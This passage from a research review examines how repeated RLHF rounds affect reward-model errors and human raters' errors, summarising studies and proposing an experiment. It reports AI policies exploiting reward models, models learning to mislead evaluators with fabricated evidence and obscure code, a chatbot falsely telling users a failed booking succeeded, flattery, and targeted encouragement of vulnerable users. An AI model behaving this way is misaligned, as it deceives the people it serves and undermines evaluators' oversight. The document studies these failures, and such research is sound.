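| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 79% |

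The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model gave them to answers without punctuation. The attacks rarely worked on a reward model other than the one they targeted. So a reward model can still have severe errors after several rounds of ordinary training, because such training is a fairly weak search for them.

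Bukharin and colleagues repaired a reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs to its training data. In each pair, the preferred answer was a good one from the starting policy and the rejected answer was an attack. They retrained the model, attacked it again and repeated the repair. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies could then train for two to three times as many steps before quality declined, though their best quality rose only slightly. Adding more attack pairs made the final policies worse. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

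Nobody labelled those 1,000 pairs by hand, because the method assumes that an answer is bad if the two reward models disagree on it so strongly. This saves human time, but the method can't find errors that both models share. If both overrate confident answers, for example, nothing steers the search towards those answers. An ordinary policy would find that error, and raters could correct it if they didn't overrate confident answers too. Deliberate search may also spend effort on gibberish that no ordinary policy would write. Because the two kinds of search find different errors, a developer could use both.

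Even after a repair, a new reward model may have other errors. Wang and colleagues trained proxies from two model families on pairs from the same pool and matched the proxies' accuracy. Neither proxy's scores depended on whether facts were right, but the policies trained against them developed opposite habits. With the Qwen proxy, policies invented details when answering 97 to 100% of questions about things that don't exist, up from 83 and 95% before training. With the Llama proxy, the rate fell to 17 and 30%, but the policies stopped answering 67 and 98% of ordinary factual questions, often explaining how to look up the answer instead.

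Correcting a known error can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that two ways of removing a reward model's preference for length made it less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer.

### When retraining reinforces an error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining the reward model can make its errors worse. The policy's answers are scored by the current reward model and also become training data for the next one. Ordinary training accounts only for the score.

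The second effect is easiest to see when the reward model learns true scores directly. If it takes a small training step on an answer $y$, its score for that answer changes by approximately

$$\Delta r(y) \approx -\eta\,\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla r(y)\|^2$$

where $U$ is the true value, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\nabla r$ the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. An overrated answer will lose points and an underrated one will gain them. A policy that added this expected change to its reward would avoid overrated answers before the correction came. It would also try underrated ones, which the ordinary loop neglects.

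Without this term, correct labels may still not be enough if the reward model is too simple. Suppose the best answers have 300 words, but the reward model can learn only that longer is better or that shorter is better. Raters first compare answers of 100 to 250 words, the reward model learns to favour longer answers, and the policy starts writing 600 words. Raters then prefer the shorter of those answers, the reward model reverses, and the policy writes 50 words. The loop never settles on 300 words, even though every label is correct.

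In a small simulation with a known optimum, the ordinary loop approached the optimum and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. The reward model was a tiny network trained on only the latest 50 samples. Giving the reward model more capacity could substantially improve the ordinary loop too.

Gauthier and colleagues also ran 500 rounds with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, retraining only the last part of the reward model. They used Qwen3.5-9B to compare the final policies on 817 truthfulness questions. One version of the correction beat the ordinary loop on 440 questions and lost on 256. This version used the simulated rater each time it chose an answer to train on, so some of its advantage may come from the extra judgements. A second version estimated the correction from the last change in the reward model's own scores and won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. Neither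 comparison includes the starting policy, so neither can show that the ordinary loop made the model worse.

Wolf and colleagues got more encouraging results, perhaps because they could retrain the whole reward model, keep all the old comparisons and restart the policy. Four rounds may also be too few for a slow failure to appear.

### Corrections during training

Developers can check for reward-model errors before a round ends. Wang and colleagues kept the reward model frozen but checked a random share of answers with a gold score during training. A checked answer received the gold score, minus a penalty if the reward model had overrated it by more than a set amount. They varied the share and the penalty together, keeping their product at 1. Two Gemma 4 models that took no part in training then compared the trained policies with the starting policy. The numbers of checks below are calculated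 from the 307,200 answers in each run.

| Share of answers checked | Size of the fine | Checks | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | about 6,100 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | about 61,400 | 71.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that frequent checks with small penalties work better than rare checks with large ones, but the frequent checks also used ten times as many gold judgements. Checking 5% of answers without any penalty gave 68.0%, so the extra information alone had a small effect at that rate, though it could matter more when 20% of answers are checked. Rare large penalties also made training erratic, because a few answers dominated each update.

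Among the partial checks, checking only answers that another reward model scored much lower gave the highest win rate (73.1%), but it was no more efficient per check. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for a check. This may mean the policy had begun to avoid the checks, but the evidence is weak because a comparison with random checks was inconclusive.

Retraining can repair some reward-model errors without new judgements. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble what the current policy writes. The policy reached a higher final reward than with ordinary PPO, which stalled early. Part of the benefit of a new round may therefore come from training the reward model on answers closer to the current policy's. However,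 reweighting gives the reward model no information about habits that never appear in the old comparisons.

### A simulated rater is right by definition

Like the earlier experiments with gold models, the study by Wolf and colleagues can show a proxy becoming a better copy of its rater but can't show a policy exploiting the rater. The gap that matters has two parts:

$$\text{proxy} - \text{truth} = (\text{proxy} - \text{rater}) + (\text{rater} - \text{truth})$$

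Repeated rounds reduce the first part. Suppose a rater has its own flaws and the final answers have the following average scores.

| | Proxy's score | Rater's score | True quality | Proxy's error | Rater's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 10 | 4 | 3.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| After round 4 | 8 | 7.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

An experiment that treats the rater's scores as the truth would show the error falling from 6 to 0.5, but not that the rater now overrates the answers by five times as much as before. The answers in this example still improved, so the loop was worth running, but a growing share of the rater's approval comes from overrating.

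In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter policy improved in each of three rounds when it was trained directly against the reward model that served as the ground truth. When the judge was instead a reward model learned from preference data, online training barely improved the policy, and the learned score kept rising while the true score fell. The first result is easy to misread because it assumes a perfect judge, which no developer has.

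A few studies simulate imperfect raters, but only in a single round. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reversed 30% of the labels at random. The policy trained against the resulting reward model had a gold score that declined late in training and a win rate of 48.7%, compared with 74.3% for a policy whose reward model had clean labels. Random errors can therefore make a reward model easier to exploit, though, as noted earlier, they average out as labels accumulate.

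*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model will probably absorb any bias that consistently pushes verdicts in one direction, and that more data doesn't reliably remove it. To test methods for detecting such bias, *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) changed 6.6% of the labels in a human dataset to favour long answers and, in a separate test, 4.2% to favour flattering ones. Labels like these could also be used to study repeated rounds, but the paper didn't do this.

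No one seems to have published an experiment that repeats the loop with a biased simulated rater. It would need only a small change to Wolf and colleagues' set-up. The gold model could add a fixed bonus for length when it labels pairs and leave the bonus out when it measures quality. Their four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on a single GPU, plus 18 hours for scoring, so computing time shouldn't be the obstacle.

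## What repeated rounds do to human raters' errors

Fresh labels correct a reward model only where raters disagree with it. If raters share its mistake, such as favoring a confident tone on a doubtful claim, they make it again in the next round and their labels reinforce it. The raters' task also becomes harder, because each new policy has learned to write what earlier raters approved.

### How training on approval hides errors

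Suppose a policy answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time. Another 8% of its answers are wrong but convincing, and 32% are obviously wrong. Raters accept every correct or convincing answer and reject the rest. Each round of training makes accepted answers four times as likely relative to rejected ones.

| | Correct | Wrong but convincing | Obviously wrong | Approval | Share of wrong answers that raters accept |
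|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 8% | 32% | 68% | 20% |
| After round 1 | 78.9% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 89.5% | 50% |
| After round 2 | 85.7% | 11.4% | 2.9% | 97.1% | 80% |
| After round 3 | 87.6% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 94% |

Approval rises here mostly because more answers are correct, up from 60% to almost 88%. But by the third round, raters accept nearly every remaining error. More rounds with the same raters won't remove these errors, because the raters treat them exactly like correct answers.

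The result is much worse on questions the policy can't answer. If 20% of its answers start out as convincing errors and 80% as obvious ones, the same training raises the convincing share to 50%, then 80%, then 94%. Approval also rises from 20% to 94%, though every answer is wrong. A developer who sees only the raters' verdicts can't tell the two cases apart.

According to a blog post about the paper *When Your AIs Deceive You*, RLHF can encourage bad behaviour whenever that behaviour looks better to evaluators than it is. Real raters are less uniform than the ones in the example. If they reject convincing errors even slightly more often than correct answers, further rounds slowly favour the correct answers, as long as the policy writes some. The error persists or grows only where raters can't tell the difference or prefer the wrong answer.

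### Two early loops with fresh labels

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using people's comparisons of one- to two-second video clips. Throughout the run, people judged new clips, a reward model learned from their comparisons, and the policy trained on the reward model's scores. With 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

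To test whether continuing feedback mattered, Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. The policies did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of the true reward, and the policy then reached situations that the clips didn't cover. The researchers conclude that human feedback generally has to continue during training. In these tests, though, a program supplied the labels using the true reward, so they were never wrong. The result is evidence that continued feedback repairs reward models, but it has no bearing on raters' errors.

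The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object is a better example of a rater's error. People saw the scene from one angle and couldn't tell whether the hand held the object. The method collects new comparisons throughout training, so they probably approved the trick many times. More comparisons of the same view would not have helped them. According to OpenAI's blog post about the method, *Learning from human preferences*, the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the image as visual cues.

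Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used the method to train GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. For each label, raters chose the best of four texts. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the texts. In the online runs, raters also judged texts from the current policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times as the labels came in. Both kinds of run used the same number of labels. Raters then compared the final policies.

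| Task | Labels | Online preferred | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |
| Continuing a story in a happy tone | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Continuing a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |

Fresh answers seemed to help with summaries and made no difference to style. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts instead of 64% and because training runs varied a lot. On the same posts, an online policy trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against one trained on 30,000, so chance can produce a gap almost as large as the one between online and offline training.

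The online policies had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Copied sentences are usually true, so the summaries still deserved much of the raters' approval. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 6 of 30 for the starting model on both.

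But raters also preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people, 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. They liked the first three sentences of the source even better than the trained policy's summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters used copying as a quick test of accuracy. Raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but not copying, so they could follow the instructions and still reward a poor summary.

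It is unclear whether the extra rounds made this worse. The offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries, but the researchers did not include it when they counted accurate summaries. Online training may have both improved accuracy and strengthened the tendency to copy. The researchers do report that constant feedback increased raters' errors in one way, by making label quality harder to check. Training needed the labels immediately, so by the time anyone identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's work. They blame this for their failure to notice and penalise the copying, and recommend collecting labels in batches instead.

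### Misleading raters without a second round

Raters' errors can also grow without new rounds of human rating. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks with known answers, then measured how well people could judge the models' outputs.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Thirty-five evaluators judged the answers and 10 judged the programs, and they earned more money for correct decisions.

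The researchers fixed every training reward in advance:

| Training reward | What people contributed | Human verdicts during training |
|---|---|---|
| General reward model for questions | 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena | none |
| Specialised reward model for questions | judgements of about 8,500 answers with arguments, made without a time limit | none |
| Passing the two simplest tests for each program | a pilot study of how evaluators test programs | none |

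The third reward is modeled on the evaluators' habits in the pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. It correlated with their verdicts more strongly (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49), and almost as strongly as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

Training used PPO, so the policies consulted these rewards constantly and the evaluators never. Correctness barely improved, but approval and evaluators' errors both rose:

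| Reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which rules out the more benign explanation that training corrected the obvious errors and left the difficult ones. Evaluators put in at least as much effort after training. They used the full three minutes on questions both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more mistakes with the trained model.

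The trained models made up better evidence for wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests for the problem. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

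To check that the flawed rewards caused the increase in misleading answers, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed all the tests. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. On the question-answering task, better arguments earned no extra reward, and the model's arguments often left evaluators unsure. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the increase.

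The experiment is a clear example of a transfer attack on people. For the questions, the people who judged the final answers were not the ones who supplied the training data, so the models had learned something that misleads people fairly generally. A developer can therefore cause much of the harm with at most one round of human labels, as long as a proxy shares enough of people's weaknesses and the policy trains on it for long enough.

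Nobody trained a further round on the evaluators' verdicts, but the error rates suggest how useful those labels would have been. After training with the specialised reward, 58.5% of verdicts were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from chance. A reward model trained on such verdicts would learn to prefer many of the wrong answers. With the other two rewards, the verdicts were right slightly more often than wrong, so a second round might have helped a little.

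Raters had only three minutes, while the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed. The absolute error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often raters with enough time would make mistakes. But the time limit was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the change by itself.

### Simulated users over several rounds

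Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a company trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their training loop does return to its judges for new ratings. They simulated the users with language models, mostly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also the model they trained.

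In each iteration, the latest policy talked to a new set of simulated users, who rated its answers from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. The policy then trained on both groups with KTO, a method similar to DPO that needs only single answers marked good or bad.

The starting model had safety training and behaved well in almost all scenarios. After a few iterations, it learned to do harmful things that earned high ratings, and its behaviour became more extreme as training continued. It encouraged users who wanted to drink, gamble or steal. When a booking tool failed, it told users, who couldn't see the error, that the booking had succeeded. It also agreed with any political opinion, however extreme. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

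In those runs, every user gave positive ratings to the harmful answers. The researchers then made only some users vulnerable in the therapy scenarios, where the policy's input included a short description of each user. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the policy learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In another run, half the users were vulnerable, and the policy learned to identify them by a trait unrelated to gullibility: they liked red, while the others liked blue.

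Williams and colleagues say that harmful behaviour took "just a few iterations" to emerge, but give no exact number for the 2% case. Their settings suggest that whole runs were short. Each scenario had 3,200 opening situations, most runs drew 160 at a time, and no situation appeared twice. If the 160 applies to each scenario, such a run could have had at most 20 iterations.

The method of selecting conversations may have helped the policy find the vulnerable minority. Out of 1,000 conversations, 20 would be with vulnerable users, and the top sixteenth, about 62, would count as a thumbs-up. If the policy pleased all 20 vulnerable users enough to put their conversations in that group, they would supply almost a third of the positive examples. In a real product, these users' influence would depend on how often they leave ratings.

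Repeated rounds probably mattered more here than in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. A safety-trained model rarely recommends theft, so a single batch of its answers would contain few or no such recommendations to reward. Over several rounds, the policy can move from slightly too much sympathy to open encouragement, because each round's best-rated answers become normal in the next. PPO can produce the same shift against a frozen reward model if that model scores the later answers as highly as users would.

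The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rounds, though, because every iteration added new ratings and there was no comparison with a single batch of the same total size. The users' tastes were also fixed by a prompt, so in the terms used here, all of the policy's many rounds were with an AI judge rather than people.

Safeguards worked only partly. When safety data made up as much as three quarters of the training data, the policy still learned much of the harmful behaviour. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the false claims about bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter often missed. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change, and in the 2% case they showed no difference at all from the starting model.

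### Feedback from real users

The best-known case in a live product is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it flattered users. OpenAI wrote the following month that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had looked good in OpenAI's usual evaluations, and users in small trials had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

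The trials couldn't reveal this error, since the users who tried the update were likely to enjoy the same flattery as the users whose ratings had trained it. The episode supports the claim that ratings from real users can reward flattery. But it involved only one update, so it doesn't show whether more rounds make the problem worse. The update also combined several changes, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much each one contributed.

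Meta's loop for its AI characters comes closer to repeated rounds with real users, but Meta measured success by engagement, which doesn't distinguish a good product from one that exploits its users' weaknesses.

Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is weak evidence that this training was the cause, because the platforms offer companionship and so may attract more people who are lonely or in distress, and their models may have had less safety training to begin with.

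### Reasons to expect smaller effects

Approval may rise mainly because answers improve. In the example at the start of this section, correct answers account for most of the gain whenever the policy can find them, and Ziegler and colleagues' summaries became far more accurate. Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters on tasks where progress was hard, so persuasion may have been the easier way to earn approval. A stronger model might have learned to give the right answer more often.

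This objection works best for tasks where raters can recognise a good answer. It is less convincing for the programs, because the same model became more accurate when trained with the perfect reward, so it was capable of improving. The reward based on evaluators' habits led it to learn something else. People would also give a stronger model harder tasks, where raters again can't check everything.

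Raters might also learn between rounds. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a more careful process than the earlier work on summaries. Raters completed paid training and stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. After each collection, the researchers checked how often raters agreed with one another, and they discussed difficult comparisons with raters in a shared chat room and in individual calls. Through this contact, raters could have learned that copied sentences don't make a good summary.

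Such feedback helps only if someone knows the right answer. Agreement between raters doesn't reveal an error that all of them make. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had also practised, and the researchers had dismissed those who performed badly, yet the trained models' answers still misled the rest. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few answers themselves may be misled in the same way.

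Targeted behaviour is even harder to catch by reading samples. If 2% of conversations involve vulnerable users, someone who reads 100 random conversations will see two of them on average, and none 13% of the time. Even a reader who sees two bad conversations may take them for isolated failures.

Paid raters have one advantage over users in that the policy normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. Williams and colleagues note an exception for raters who chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's did, because their messages give the policy information about them.

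The simulated users may be too gullible. Real people who want to stop gambling might resent a chatbot that encourages them to gamble. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and users who are happier after taking a harmful risk, but argue that a small minority of vulnerable users is enough for the policy to learn harmful behaviour.

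Whether a small minority of vulnerable users is enough to teach the policy a bad habit in practice depends on how many ratings they leave. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, 2% of them with vulnerable users, and 1% of conversations receive a rating. That gives 200 ratings a day from vulnerable users. If these users give a thumbs-up to 55% of the rated responses that show the bad habit and 45% of those that give good advice, a few days' ratings are enough to detect the preference. But the policy also has to recognise these users, and until it does, everyone else's ratings push against the habit. The simulations show that training can overcome this when the cues are clear and the ratings consistent, but real cues and ratings would be much noisier.

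### The missing experiment

No published study seems to vary the number of human rounds, keep the number of labels fixed, and measure raters' errors at each setting. Ziegler and colleagues did the first two but didn't compare how often raters misjudged the online and offline policies. Wen and colleagues measured raters' errors carefully but collected no new labels during training. Williams and colleagues ran many rounds without human judges.

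An experiment could combine these designs. It would use questions with known answers, which neither the raters nor the reward model would see. Each version of the loop would receive 12,000 human comparisons in total:

| Version | Rounds | Comparisons per round | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 1 | 12,000 | the starting policy |
| Few rounds | 3 | 4,000 | the starting policy, then the latest policy |
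| Many rounds | 12 | 1,000 | the starting policy, then the latest policy |

After every round, the researchers would train a new reward model on all the comparisons so far, restart the policy from its original weights, and train it for the same number of steps with the same KL penalty. The final policies would differ only in which answers the raters had judged. A second set of runs would replace the raters' verdicts with correct ones. In those runs, extra rounds could correct the reward model's errors but couldn't reinforce a rater's mistake, so the difference between the two sets would show the effect of the raters' errors.

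Raters who had supplied no labels would judge the final policies under the usual time limit. Their judgments would give the approval rate $A$, and the known answers would give the quality $Q$. The researchers would also measure how often raters accept wrong answers on questions that all the policies get wrong. If extra rounds mainly repair the reward model, $Q$ should rise along with $A$. If they mainly reinforce raters' mistakes, $A$ should rise while $Q$ stays level, and raters should accept more of the wrong answers. If raters accept about half of the wrong answers, the researchers would need roughly 1,600 wrong answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points.

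The cost would be substantial but not prohibitive. Each version should run at least three times because training runs vary so much. All the runs could share the first 12,000 comparisons, which involve only the starting policy. The later rounds of the other two versions would together need 19,000 more per repetition, for a total of 69,000 over three repetitions. At three minutes each, these would take 3,450 hours. At the rates Wen and colleagues paid for questions, $1.50 to $3 per judgement, they would cost between about $100,000 and $200,000, plus the cost of the final evaluation.

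Another version could test whether raters learn. Between rounds, the researchers would show half of the raters the correct answers to some questions they had misjudged, and train a separate policy on each group's labels. If the raters who get feedback accept fewer wrong answers than the others at first, but no longer do by the last round, their policy has probably learned to mislead them in new ways.
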